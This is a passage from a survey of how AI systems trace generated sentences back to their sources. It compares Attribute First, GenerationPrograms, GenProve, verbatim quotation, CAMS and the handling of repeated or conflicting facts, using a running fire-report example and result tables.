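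Choosing among candidates is slow because each one requires two more probability calculations, one of them over nearly the whole input. Training on pairs moves these calculations to the training stage. Both approaches need the model's probabilities, so an outside developer can't use either on a model whose owner doesn't reveal them.

### Choosing the sources first

Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, reversed the order. Their system selects the source text before it writes anything:

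1. A model copies out the passages that matter for the task. A program finds each passage in the documents and drops any that it can't find.
2. The model groups the passages, one group for each future sentence, and puts the groups in order.
3. The model writes one sentence at a time from the next group and the sentences already written.

The group of source sentences used to write a sentence becomes its trace. For the fire report, the system might put the two times from the fire log in one group and the two hospital sentences in another. It could reasonably leave out C1 as repetition, and the trace would then lack that equivalent evidence.

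Every sentence written this way has a source, because the system can't start a sentence without a group. But the group may not support the sentence. The model's input in step 3 includes the text around the highlighted passages, so the model can add a detail from an unmarked line. It can also misstate the content of the highlighted passages.

The researchers compared this with asking the same model, Gemini, to cite whole documents as it wrote. They also tried a variant that combines steps 2 and 3 in one request. The entailment model TRUE judged whether the cited text supported each sentence:

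| Task | Method | Cited tokens per sentence | Supported sentences | Sentences without a citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | Cite documents | 844 | 89% | 3.4% |
| News summaries | Choose first | 93 | 80% | 0% |
| News summaries | Choose first, steps 2 and 3 combined | 75 | 73% | 1.5% |
| Long answers | Cite documents | 2,153 | 50% | 26.9% |
| Long answers | Choose first | 65 | 79% | 0% |
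| Long answers | Choose first, steps 2 and 3 combined | 48 | 89% | 0% |

For summaries, the reader has about a ninth as much text to check, but fewer sentences are fully supported. This is the same trade-off as in the LAQuer tests.

Choosing sources first looks better in every way for the long answers, but the comparison is less certain there. TRUE's judgments agree poorly with people's on long texts, so some of the citations to whole documents may have failed only because TRUE handled 2,000 tokens badly. Slobodkin and colleagues also found that people checked the shorter citations in roughly half the time. Guan's CAMS system, which extracts claims before summarizing, takes a similar approach.

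### Writing a program of text operations

Wan, Hirsch and colleagues (2025), in *GenerationPrograms*, went further and had the model write a small computer program before it wrote the text. Each line of the program describes one output sentence. The program can call four operations: paraphrase, compression, fusion (merging several sentences into one) and extraction. For the first half of t2, the line could be:

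```
fusion(B1, C1, instruction="Say how many people went to hospital")
```

The system then sends B1, C1 and the instruction to a language model, which returns the merged sentence. Operations can be nested, so a line could fuse two sentences and then compress the result. Each output sentence therefore has a tree, with the source sentences at the bottom, any intermediate sentences in the middle, and the finished sentence at the top. A reader can follow every step back, and a program can collect the source sentences as the trace.

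The tree also provides a kind of relation label, so the relation doesn't have to be guessed afterwards. If a line calls the compression operation, the system attempted a compression, though the result may not be faithful.

Unlike the writer in *Attribute First*, the model that carries out an operation is given only the named sentences and the instruction, so it can't borrow directly from other parts of the documents. But the instruction can still include information from those parts, because the model that wrote it was given all the documents. If the instruction above were "Say that seven residents went to hospital", the word "residents" would enter the report without coming from B1 or C1.

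Wan and colleagues compared the system with a prompt from ALCE that asks for numbered citations in the running text. GPT-4o did the writing in both cases:

| Task | Citation F1, prompt | Citation F1, programs | Sentences without a citation, prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions (ASQA) | 54.2 | 79.4 | 16% |
| Long answers (LFQA) | 54.0 | 82.8 | 36% |
| News summaries | 55.2 | 90.0 | 32% |

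With programs, every sentence had a citation. The prompt sometimes led to too many citations rather than too few. In one example about religion in public schools, GPT-4o attached twenty to a single sentence.

It's unclear whether using programs made the answers worse. On the long answers, word overlap with a reference answer fell from 39.9 with the prompt to 32.3 with programs. But when GPT-4o graded the content, the scores were 87.5 for the prompt and 86.7 for programs, a difference that could easily be chance. Two people who compared 25 pairs of answers with the references rated the programs' answers higher, at 4.3 out of 5 against 3.8. The overlap apparently fell because the wording was further from the references, not because the content was.

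A trace of this kind is reliable only if the output of every step follows from its input. As measured by TRUE, this held for 95.5% of the steps for long answers and 85.8% for ASQA. If errors were independent, a sentence produced in two steps at the ASQA rate would be faithful at both steps only 74% of the time.

Separate steps let the system repair one without rewriting the whole answer. When TRUE rejected a step's output, the researchers generated five new versions and used the first that TRUE accepted. This raised citation F1 on ASQA from 79.4 to 83.4, but TRUE also scored the citations, so the gain is partly circular. The long-answer test is better evidence because GPT-4o did the scoring. F1 rose there from 82.8 to 85.5, though the test has only 45 questions.

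An answer took 12.7 seconds with programs and 3.7 seconds with the prompt. The repairs added 1.8 seconds. Reasoning is a harder limit than speed. Wan and colleagues say complex reasoning is outside the system's scope because its operations only rework text. The fusion operation might subtract 02:14 from 05:44 if instructed to, but the design doesn't check the arithmetic. For t1, a designer would want to add an operation that calculates.

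The system can also trace a finished text, by writing a program that would rebuild it. On the long answers, this found the marked source sentences with an F1 of 46.7 for whole answers, compared with 13.1 for asking GPT-4o for the sources directly. (The published figures for single sentences are inconsistent: average precision of 53.4 and recall of 37.3 allow an F1 of at most 43.9, but the table gives 47.4.)

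Wan and colleagues describe these rebuilt programs as showing which sources contributed to the text. That is true if the program produced the text. If someone else wrote it, the program shows one way to produce the text from the sources, and the writer may have used another.

### Training on labelled links

GenProve, by Wei and colleagues, produces the most detailed source record of the systems here. After each sentence, the model writes a tag containing that sentence's labelled trace. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, in two stages on their dataset, ReFInE.

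The first stage is ordinary fine-tuning. The model sees a question, the documents and a reference answer with its tags, and training makes that exact output more probable. The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same question, a program scores each one, and training makes the better answers more probable. The score has two parts:

$$R = \alpha R_{\text{sim}} + \beta R_{\text{prov}}$$

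$R_{\text{sim}}$ rewards similarity to the reference answer. For each generated sentence, the program finds the reference sentence with the closest meaning, measured by embeddings. If the cosine similarity between the two is below 0.45, the generated sentence scores 0. Otherwise its score is their ROUGE-L, which is based on their longest common subsequence. $R_{\text{sim}}$ is the average score over the generated sentences.

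$R_{\text{prov}}$ rewards correct links and goes in the other direction. For each of the $M$ reference sentences, the program finds the closest generated sentence and compares their two sets of triples:

$$R_{\text{prov}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M} g_k \, F_1(k)$$

Here $F_1(k)$ is the F1 of the triples for reference sentence $k$, and $g_k$ is 0 if the two sentences have a similarity below 0.50 and 1 otherwise. A triple counts only if the document, sentence and label all match.

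Removing one part of the reward at a time shows how each part affects the results. BLEU and METEOR both compare the answer's wording with the reference, but BLEU depends more on how much of the answer appears in the reference, while METEOR depends more on how much of the reference appears in the answer.

| Training | F1 for links | BLEU | METEOR | Model judge, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages, full reward | 51.2 | 42.2 | 59.4 | 3.14 |
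| Fine-tuning only | 50.5 | 41.8 | 60.0 | 2.62 |
| No similarity reward | 60.3 | 24.6 | 55.0 | 2.71 |
| No reward for links | 24.7 | 11.9 | 25.1 | 2.20 |

Without the similarity reward, the links improved by nine points but the answers got worse. This may be because $R_{\text{prov}}$ is computed only over reference sentences, so the model isn't penalized for adding extra sentences to its answer. Longer answers with unneeded material would explain why BLEU fell so much more than METEOR.

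Without the reward for links, the model may instead have written too little. $R_{\text{sim}}$ averages over the sentences the model writes, so one safe sentence can earn a high score. METEOR fell from 59 to 25, which is consistent with very short answers. If this is right, the two rewards work together more because $R_{\text{sim}}$ discourages additions and the link reward discourages omissions than because one protects the text and the other the links.

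### Why GenProve's lead is hard to interpret

GenProve's F1 of 51.2 was the highest of the 15 models tested. The ratings that experts gave the answers and links, out of 5, are much closer together:

| Model | F1 for links | Links, rated by people | Answers, rated by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProve | 51.2 | 3.83 | 4.29 |
| GLM-4.5 | 44.6 | 2.90 | 4.15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.9 | 3.23 | 4.36 |
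| Qwen3-8B, before training | 32.5 | 2.63 | 4.03 |
| GPT-5 | 17.9 | 3.17 | 4.24 |

GPT-5's F1 is less than half of Gemini's, but people rated its links almost as highly. They also rated GPT-5 above GLM-4.5, whose F1 is two and a half times GPT-5's. Something other than link quality must be lowering GPT-5's F1.

Exact matching to one reference answer is the likely cause. It gives no credit for equivalent evidence, such as C1 in place of B1, or for calling a close paraphrase a quotation when the reference calls it a compression. A model also loses credit if it merges two reference sentences that have one source each. Its single tag then contains both sources, and comparing it with either reference sentence finds one correct source and one superfluous one.

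GenProve learned these conventions from thousands of links made by the same people in the same way, while the other models were given only instructions and one example. Fine-tuning alone raised Qwen3-8B from 32.5 to 50.5, and reinforcement learning then added only 0.7, even though $R_{\text{prov}}$ is nearly identical to the test score. The F1 scores therefore mostly compare a model trained for this test with models that weren't. Separating skill at tracing from familiarity with ReFInE would require fine-tuning the other models on the same data, or testing GenProve on answers and links from a different group.

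People still rated GenProve's links highest, so the training probably taught it something beyond the conventions. It is a small model, and matching much larger ones on answers while beating them on links is a good result. But the raters weren't entirely independent of the reference, because they had to give a model zero for any relation label that the reference contained and the model never used.

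GenProve still has the most trouble with inferences. Human raters gave it 4.16 for quotations, 2.57 for compressions and 1.94 for inferences. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 0.16 for inferences and GPT-5 got 0.63. When Wei and colleagues counted only documents, GenProve's F1 was 92.4, so it nearly always names the right document but often gets the sentence or the label wrong. It also sometimes leaves out a tag or puts it after the wrong sentence.

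ReFInE is smaller than it first appears, and its inputs are short. The article reports 12,540 instances for fine-tuning, 5,256 for reinforcement learning and 4,838 for testing, but its other totals imply only about 2,900 answers, so the larger figures are probably counts of links. During training, the question, documents and tagged answer were limited to 2,048 tokens in total, whereas LongCite's inputs could have up to 128,000. GenProve's results therefore provide little evidence of how well it would trace text to a long contract or a patient's full record.

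### Quoting word for word

In the fourth design, the model copies a passage from the source and puts it next to the claim, so the reader can check the claim without opening the document. A string search of the source catches invented quotations.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), who are not the LongCite group, tested 14 models on this task in *Verifiable by Construction*. They used four American guidelines on heart disease prevention, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. A model wrote three questions for each of 74 subsections (222 in total), one asking for a fact, one about an invented patient and one about how to discuss the topic with a patient. Another model retrieved the relevant sections, and all 14 models received the same ones. Each model had to answer in two or three short sentences and follow each claim with a section name and a short exact quotation.

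The evaluation works as a series of stages, and a claim has to pass each one to reach the next:

1. A model picks out the sentences that make a checkable clinical claim.
2. A program checks whether a citation directly follows the claim.
3. A program searches the cited section for the quotation. It ignores differences in capitals, spacing and minor symbols, and allows an ellipsis in the middle.
4. A model judges whether the quotations that passed support the claim fully, partly or not at all. It sees the question, the claim and the quotations, and nothing else.

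The final score is the share of all claims that get through every stage with full support. Here are six of the models, with each figure a percentage of that model's claims. The last column gives the result of a second search for better quotations:

| Model | Has a citation | Has an exact quotation | At least partly supported | Fully supported | After second search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 100.0 | 99.1 | 98.9 | 78.3 | 92.8 |
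| GPT-5.4 | 99.8 | 98.3 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 73.5 | 92.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 97.7 | 37.1 | 85.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 98.5 | 97.9 | 97.3 | 33.1 | 88.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 56.5 | 47.0 | 24.9 | 38.6 |

The stage-by-stage results show that Opus 5 and Haiku 4.5 fail differently, although a single final score would make them look similar. Haiku 4.5 often copied inaccurately, so only 69% of its quotations passed the search. Every quotation from Opus 5 passed, but most didn't cover the whole claim.

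Some early failures depend on how citations are counted. GPT-4.1 mini tended to put all its citations at the end of the answer, but a citation counted only for the claim just before it. Under this rule, 50% of its claims had a citation, compared with 86% if each citation could cover up to five claims.

### Why an exact quotation can be too short

In one answer, Opus 5 wrote that a pregnant patient should be told about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day from the twelfth week to lower the risk of preeclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. The quotation supports the drug, the dose and the purpose, but doesn't mention the twelfth week. A clinician who reads the quotation will find it genuine and may not notice that the timing has no support.

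Of the 401 claims from Opus 5 that their quotations did not fully support, 347 contained a detail that the quotation lacked. In another 40, the claim made a recommendation sound stronger than the source did. The rest applied a statement to too broad a group of patients or turned an association into a cause.

Long sentences make the problem worse because they contain more details to support. More than half of the Opus 5 claims with an exact quotation had at least 35 words, and the quotations fully supported only 28% of those. Even among claims of fewer than 25 words, the quotations fully supported only 59%, compared with 81% for GPT-5.4. Length therefore explains some of the gap between the two models, but much of it remains unexplained.

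The instructions explain another part of the loss. The prompt asked for a short passage, and when Zhang and colleagues asked instead for a passage that supported every point of the claim, full support rose from 37.1% to 54.0% for Opus 5 and from 75.6% to 88.2% for GPT-5.4. Quotations became about 27% longer across all the models. So 37.1% partly reflects how literally Opus 5 followed the word "short", and a developer can recover some of the loss by changing one line of the prompt. The 37.1% also comes from a single run; the average over three runs was 41.2%.

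In the second search, DeepSeek-V4 Flash received the claim and all the sections the writer had read, and looked for a passage stating the missing detail. It found one for 316 of the partly supported claims from Opus 5, which raised the total from 37.1% to 85.1%. Most of the unsupported details were therefore probably in the guidelines, but Opus 5 had not quoted them.

The 85.1% is probably somewhat too high. A program checked that each new passage appeared in the guideline, but no judge rechecked whether the old and new quotations together supported the claim. DeepSeek-V4 Flash had also been the judge in stage 4. It agreed with two of the researchers on about 90% of 70 cases there, but Grok 4.3, as judge, accepted fewer claims from every model.

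The second search is a promising design because the writer can keep its quotations short, and a separate step can add evidence where a judge finds a gap. However, it gives the reader more text and requires another model call for each gap.

Adding quotations wouldn't help with t3. Its words match C2 exactly, and the judge in stage 4 receives only the question, the claim and the quotation, so t3 would probably pass every stage unless the judge also received the rest of C2.

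## Facts found in several documents, and documents that disagree

A system that records its sources as it writes still has to determine what to record when several documents are relevant to one sentence. They may supply different parts of the sentence, repeat the same fact, or disagree. For example, suppose the input for the fire report also includes a one-line police statement, D1: "Nine people were taken to hospital."

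| Situation | Sentence in the report | Sources | What the trace should show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different parts | "It took three and a half hours to control the fire, and seven people went to hospital." | A1 and A2 for the duration, B1 or C1 for the number | Every source the reader needs, and the part it supports |
| Same fact | "Seven people went to hospital." | B1 or C1 | Every place that gives the fact, marked as alternatives, and whether one copies another |
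| Disagreement | "Seven people went to hospital." | B1 and C1 for, D1 against | Both sides, with the speaker and date of each |

The sources of the first sentence combine as (A1 and A2) and (B1 or C1). To check it, a reader needs both lines of the fire log but only one of the other two sentences. The traces used by Zhu and colleagues and by Wei and colleagues can't express this because they are flat lists. They would contain four triples, without showing that A2 is required or that B1 could replace C1. A simple fix is to group the sources by fact: {A1}, {A2}, {B1, C1}. The reader then needs one sentence from each group.

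D1 doesn't belong in any of these groups, because it counts against the sentence. It needs a label that marks it as a contradiction.

### Equivalent evidence

The equivalent evidence for a fact is the set of all places in the input that each establish it alone. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, turn this into a scoring rule. They split what an answer needs into fact units. For each unit $u$, they define

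$$E(u) = \{\text{marked sources of } u\} \cup \{\text{strict copies of } u\}$$

A strict copy gives the same value for the same thing, as C1 does for the number of people taken to hospital. A loose copy, such as "Several people were taken to hospital", supports a similar conclusion less precisely and doesn't count. A1 and A2 aren't copies of each other, because both are needed to establish the duration.

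In the earlier scoring example, annotators had marked B1 and B2 as the sources of t2, and the system lost credit for returning C1 and B2. Sentence t2 rests on two facts: seven people came in, and two of them went home. If C1 is accepted in place of B1, the system has covered both:

| Target sentence | Returned sources | Precision, before and after | Recall, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| t1 | A2 | 1 → 1 | 1/2 → 1/2 |
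| t2 | C1, B2 | 1/2 → 1 | 1/2 → 1 |
| t3 | C2, C1 | 1/2 → 1/2 | 1 → 1 |

$$\text{macro precision} = \frac{1 + 1 + 0.5}{3} = 0.83 \qquad \text{macro recall} = \frac{0.5 + 1 + 1}{3} = 0.83$$

Both were 0.67 before. Micro precision and recall rise from 3/5 (0.60) to 4/5 (0.80). The remaining errors are the missing A1 for t1 and the unneeded C1 for t3.

Accepting C1 here is slightly lenient, since "them" in B2 refers to the patients in B1. Sentences are also equivalent only for a particular fact, so C1 can replace B1 as a source for the number but not for the smoke inhalation.

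Annotators can also make the opposite mistake and mark both B1 and C1 as required. A system that returns only B1 then gets a recall of 1/2, even though B1 fully supports the fact.

C1 supports the fact but doesn't independently confirm it, because its number came from the hospital. Neither scoring rule records this dependence. A trace could record it by adding a link from C1 to B1, at least when the article names its source, as this one does.

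### How often facts repeat

Yuan and colleagues audited two sets of questions about long documents with charts, tables and images. In a test sample from MMLongBench-Doc, a strict copy of a needed fact appeared outside the marked evidence for 19.5% of the 154 applicable questions. In about half of these cases the copy was in a different medium, typically a sentence that restated a value from a chart. Copies were common in financial reports, which give the same figure in several statements, and rare in tutorial slides. In the other set, MMDocRAG, each question comes with 15 candidate passages and images. For 28% of the questions, an unmarked candidate supplied a needed fact by itself.

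The true rates are probably higher, because Claude, the language model that labelled the questions, seems to have missed some copies. Two people independently relabelled 60 of the questions. In each set, they found copies in 2 of the 15 questions that Claude had labelled as having none. Correcting for this raises the MMLongBench-Doc figure to 30–33%. But with only 15 questions, the miss rate could be from 4% to 38%, which would put the corrected figure between about 23% and 50%.

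Repeated facts also affect how systems rank. Yuan and colleagues rescored the published outputs of 91 systems on 200 MMDocRAG questions, giving credit for a marked passage if the system had cited other passages that covered the same facts. This reversed the order of 11.4% of pairs among the 65 systems with an original F1 of at least 0.5. GPT-4.1 with image input stayed first, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 9th to 19th, and a fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 20th to 4th.

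The reason has more to do with recall than with precision. In 46% of the questions, the marked passages repeated one another, so the original score rewarded systems that cited every copy. The fine-tuned Qwen models cited 1.5 to 2 passages per question, while the systems that fell furthest cited about five. Accepting unmarked copies as correct citations hardly changed the ranking by itself.

In 41% of the reversed pairs, the original scores were nearly tied, differing by less than 0.01. The share of reversals fell to 2.9% and 8.6% when two smaller open models were used to decide what counts as a copy, though these models missed many copies that paired an image with text.

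This audit concerns copies within a document. Cho and Lee (2026), in *RARE*, looked for repeated facts across whole collections. A language model split passages into facts, an embedding search found similar facts in other passages, and a language model judged whether they were equivalent. Cho and Lee then generated questions that needed between one and four facts, and counted any equivalent passage as correct. The last column shows how often a retriever's top ten passages contained everything needed for a four-fact question:

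| Collection | Facts repeated in another passage | Average similarity of passages | All four facts found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual reports of six technology companies | 63.2% | 35.1% | 8.5% |
| US patents | 49.7% | 29.0% | 27.9% |
| US Code (federal statutes) | 25.1% | 40.7% | 5.0% |
| Wikipedia | 1.4% | 8.8% | 66.4% |

The retriever found the needed fact for 90.1% of the annual-report questions that required only one. If it had found each of four facts independently at that rate, it would have found all four for about 66% of the questions, far more than the actual 8.5%. Cho and Lee attribute the shortfall to near-duplicates, which fill the top ten with repeats of one fact and leave no room for the others. Near-duplicates would also be a problem for a tracer that retrieves candidates for a multi-source sentence, since ten articles repeating the hospital's number could displace the fire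 log.

But similarity may matter more than repetition. The US Code has the fewest repeated facts of the three specialized collections, but it has the most similar passages and the worst results. Repetition can even help a retriever, because it can find a repeated fact in more places. Four collections are too few to separate the effects of similarity and repetition.

These rates are an upper limit on repetition between documents, because the other passage can belong to the same document. News articles provide more direct evidence. Guan's CAMS system extracted about 320,000 claims from 5,622 sets of news articles, or about 57 per set. After it merged claims with the same meaning, about 36 groups per set remained. More than a third of the claims therefore repeated another claim in the same set, although a few of these may repeat a claim from the same article.

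### How models do with several documents

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CiteVQA*, tested whether models can point to their evidence in PDF files. The benchmark has 1,897 questions about 711 documents with an average of 41 pages. A model has to answer and draw a box around each paragraph, table or figure it relied on. Some questions come with one document. Others come with several, and the evidence is either all in one of them or spread over more than one:

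| Model | Measure | One document | Several documents, evidence in one | Several documents, evidence in several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Page recall | 88.5% | 79.9% | 75.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | Box recall | 35.9% | 25.7% | 25.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | Answer score | 87.6 | 88.3 | 84.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Page recall | 88.8% | 91.5% | 81.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Box recall | 68.9% | 69.4% | 55.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Answer score | 86.7 | 88.0 | 82.8 |

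Page recall is the share of essential evidence pages that a model cites. It is lower for both GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro when the evidence is spread over several documents, but apparently for different reasons. Most of GPT-5.4's drop occurs as soon as the input includes other documents, even if only one contains the evidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro's recall falls only when it has to cite more than one document. The three groups contain different questions, which may explain some of the difference.

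The answers get worse by much less than the citations do. Between the first and last columns, GPT-5.4's answer score drops by about three points, while its page recall drops by 13.

These figures depend on how Ma and colleagues chose the essential evidence. They collected a package of evidence for each question, hid one item at a time, and counted an item as essential if a model could then no longer answer. If two items in the package give the same fact, hiding either one leaves the other, so neither counts as essential. Ma and colleagues dropped any question with no essential item. A model also gets no credit in page or box recall for citing a copy of a fact outside the package. The benchmark groups documents on related subjects, which makes such copies more likely when there are several documents. Yuan and colleagues have not audited this benchmark, so how much this matters is unknown.

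Smaller models may also favour whichever documents come first. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* tested Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B on medical questions with five documents each, and 81.8% of their citations pointed to the first two documents, compared with 40% if citations were spread evenly. Part of this preference would be reasonable if the most useful documents tended to come first. A developer can check how much depends on position in any model by shuffling the documents and asking again.

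### Merging claims before writing

CAMS handles repeated facts by working out which claims are the same before it writes anything:

1. A language model splits each document into standalone claims and copies out the words behind each one. From B1, it might write "Seven people went to hospital after the fire" and quote "Seven people were brought in".
2. A program searches the document for the quotation and stores its position. It accepts small differences in wording, and discards the claim if it finds no good match.
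3. The program groups claims with similar embeddings. An entailment model confirms that two claims are the same by checking that each follows from the other.
4. The program collects pairs of claims that are similar but unmerged, or that share a name or number. An entailment model flags the pairs that contradict each other.
5. A small trained model scores each group on its importance and on how well its quotations support it. The program picks the best groups one at a time, with a penalty for overlap with those already chosen.
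6. A language model writes the summary from the chosen claims and ends each sentence with the labels of the groups it used. The program looks up the stored quotations for those labels.
7. An entailment model checks that the quotations support the sentence as a whole and each fact in it. The system tries up to two repairs and deletes the sentence if they fail.

The two-way check in step 3 matters because similar claims can be incompatible. Guan's example is "30 killed" and "47 killed", which have similar embeddings. Without the check, the share of merged pairs that were really equivalent fell from 90% to 71%. (The reported recall also fell, from 78% to 73%, which is odd because a check that can only reject merges shouldn't help the system find more of them.)

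Splitting the documents into claims before comparing them also matters. As whole sentences, B1 and C1 would fail a two-way check because C1 doesn't mention smoke inhalation. Their claims about the number of people would pass, so CAMS could attach both sources to that number and trace the smoke inhalation to B1 alone.

CAMS doesn't record whether one document copied another. In step 5, it treats a claim as more important when more documents contain it. A statement that ten newspapers copied from one agency report would therefore be more likely to appear in the summary than a fact that one reporter established alone.

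### Whether merging finds more sources

To test the tracing separately from the writing, Guan gave the systems 450 statements from human-written news summaries. For each one, people had marked supporting passages in at least two articles. A returned passage had to overlap sufficiently with a marked one to count:

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Attribute First*, by Slobodkin and colleagues | 61% | 38% | 47% |
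| Always add a second document | 55% | 57% | 56% |
| CAMS without merging across documents | 62% | 31% | 41% |
| CAMS | 75% | 64% | 69% |
| CAMS, given correct claims | 89% | 81% | 85% |

The second row is a control for over-citing. It adds a passage from the second-best document to every citation, whether or not that passage supports the statement. Every statement in this test has at least two sources, so a second citation has a good chance of being right. This rule beats *Attribute First* on F1 and achieves 19 of the 26 points of recall that separate *Attribute First* from CAMS. Recall alone would therefore be weak evidence for CAMS, but CAMS found more sources than the control and also had much higher precision, 75% against 55%.

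The merging step accounts for the gain in recall. Without it, CAMS found fewer of the sources than *Attribute First* did, because each claim was linked only to the document it came from. CAMS still missed more than a third of the sources. Much of this loss seems to begin when the language model splits documents into claims, since recall rose to 81% when the system received correct claims (last row).

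Guan also tested whether it helps to choose the sources before writing. A second version of CAMS used the same claims, groups and writer, but left out the labels and looked for the sources of each sentence afterwards. Citation precision was 79%, against 84% for the normal version, and recall was 78% against 81%. Coverage differed more. The second version left 11% of sentences without a citation and gave the rest fewer sources per claim (1.3 against 1.8), because the search tended to return only the best-matching group. Guan concludes that citing first improves accuracy only a little and is useful mainly because it leaves no sentence without a source.

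CAMS costs about eight times as much as asking a model for a summary with citations in a single call. It makes 7 to 14 calls and takes 75 seconds per summary, versus 10 for the single call. Processing the documents in parallel cuts this to about 35 seconds. Since readers check its citations faster, Guan calculates that they save more time than the extra machine time once they check three claims. That comparison treats a minute of computing as equal to a minute of a lawyer's or doctor's time, so it probably understates the benefit for professional work. For a summary that people only skim, the extra expense brings very little benefit.

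### A guaranteed link and a guaranteed truth

Every sentence in a CAMS summary is linked to a real passage in a source document, however badly the models perform, because the program discards claims whose quotations it can't find and sentences without valid labels. Guan points out that any system can guarantee this if it requires labels and stores what they refer to.

The guarantee doesn't cover whether the passage supports the sentence. In Guan's samples, 10% of the extracted claims did not follow from their quotations, and filtering reduced this to 6%. The program matched 4% of the quotations to the wrong occurrence of the same words. Of the merged pairs, 10% were not equivalent, so a citation could lead to a document that makes a slightly different claim. The final check catches some of these errors, but the entailment model it relies on also makes mistakes.

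As with word-for-word quoting, sentence t3 could pass every check, because its four words are in C2 and quoting only those words leaves out Ana Ruiz. If a source is wrong, a sentence that it fully supports is also false.

All of these results come from short inputs of English news. The main test used sets of 2.8 articles on average, with about 1,200 words in total. A hospital stay with hundreds of notes would produce thousands of claims, many of them copied and some out of date, and nobody has tested whether the merging step still works at that scale. Using a weaker model does not seem to be a serious obstacle, since recall of distributed sources was still 59% with the open model Llama 3.1 70B.

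### When documents disagree

In the fire example, the police statement gives the number of people as nine, and the hospital statement gives it as seven. Both can be right if two people went to another hospital, or if the police counted people whom the ambulance crews later sent home. An entailment model would probably still flag the pair as a contradiction. A trace that shows both numbers, with who gave each one and when, leaves the question open, and the reader can call the police or the hospital to check.

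Models often settle the question without telling the reader. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models pairs of conflicting descriptions of invented people, places and products, so the models couldn't know the answer from training. Each model chose between the two values, first with no source named and then with a source attached to each description. The effect of the sources is the change in the probability of answer A:

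$$\text{preference} = P(A \mid \text{sources named}) - P(A \mid \text{no sources named})$$

All 13 models had consistent preferences, and 11 of them favoured government agencies and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. Schuster and colleagues could reverse these preferences by repeating the information from the less credible source. If three websites copied Ana Ruiz's remark and the fire service reported that the exits were open, a model might favour the websites' version, although all three depend on one person. Further training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preferences.

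When Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered", most models rarely chose it, although nothing in the input could settle the conflict. Unlike a multiple-choice answer, a summary can report both values, but models often don't do this.

Guan measured this on DiverseSumm, a collection of 245 news stories with about ten articles each. A conflict counted as reported if the summary gave both sides and attributed each to a document that contained it:

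| System | Conflicts reported |
|---|---|
| One call to a language model | 18% |
| *Attribute First* | 22% |
| CAMS | 61% |

In one set of articles about a drug recall, a company blamed an impurity on an outside solvent supplier, while US Food and Drug Administration investigators traced it to the company's own plant in Ohio. The summary from a single model call linked the impurity to the supplier and left out the investigators' finding. CAMS flagged the two claims as a contradiction before writing, so its writer received both.

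The size of the gap is harder to interpret because CAMS has a fixed rule to report both sides of any conflict it selects, whereas Guan describes the single call only as a request for a summary with citations. A prompt that asked for disagreements might have narrowed the gap. Guan also reports that CAMS attributed each side correctly 73% of the time, which is puzzling because a conflict counted as reported only if it was attributed correctly. If the 73% applies to the 61% of conflicts that CAMS reported, CAMS correctly attributed only about 45% of all conflicts.

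### Scoring how a text handles disagreement

The usual support scores can't detect these omissions. They accept a claim if any document supports it, even if another document contradicts it. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, instead compare each claim with each document separately and label the document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant. A claim is in conflict if it has at least one document on each side. One of their two scores is the share of a text's claims that are in conflict. The other averages the following ratio over the claims, where $D^+$ is the set of supporting documents and $D^-$ the set of contradicting ones:

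$$\frac{|D^-|}{|D^+| + |D^-|}$$

For "Seven people went to hospital", the hospital statement and the news article are in $D^+$ and the police statement is in $D^-$, so the ratio is 1/3. Without the news article it would be 1/2, so the article makes the disagreement look milder without adding evidence about the number. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats all documents equally. Grouping documents by where they got their information would give a better ratio, if a system could identify those sources.

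The method is good at detecting conflicts. On 2,293 claims with supplied documents, Gemini 3.5 Flash detected conflicts with an F1 of 0.94. It caught 90% of the conflicts, and 98% of the conflicts it flagged were real according to the labels. Liu and colleagues examined 50 of the errors and found that 28 came from faulty labels. But many of the test conflicts were artificial, such as a passage with one altered fact, and real ones can be less obvious.

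Getting a model to write about conflicts properly may be harder. Liu and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 Mini to write 100 short reports from documents that disagreed. On average, 51.3% of the claims in a report were in conflict. Detailed instructions to hedge, name sources and point out disagreements lowered the average only to 50.2%. With Qwen3-32B, the same instructions raised it from 53.9% to 55.8%.

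Liu and colleagues suggest the scoring method as a possible reason for the small effect, so these figures don't show that the instructions failed. If a model follows the instructions and writes, "The hospital reported seven patients; the police reported nine," the method may split this into two claims and count each as contradicted by the other side's document, although the sentence handles the disagreement well. A better test would count a conflict as handled if the text gives both values and names the right speaker for each, as in the DiverseSumm study.

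Telling a model about specific conflicts in its sources seems to help more. In another experiment, four models answered two-choice questions about common misconceptions, using ten web pages per question. They answered again after receiving the results of the conflict check. Accuracy rose for all four, for example from 84.9% to 89.0% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. General instructions to weigh the evidence carefully raised that model's accuracy only to 86.8%.

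The second answer was occasionally worse. When asked whether chewing gum is illegal in Singapore, the model first chose the reference answer, which is that only importing and selling it are illegal. The conflict check then correctly found that the pages disagreed, but the model still had to choose between them. It switched to the wrong answer because four of the ten pages contained the same mistake, that chewing gum is illegal too.

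## Testing whether the model used the source it names

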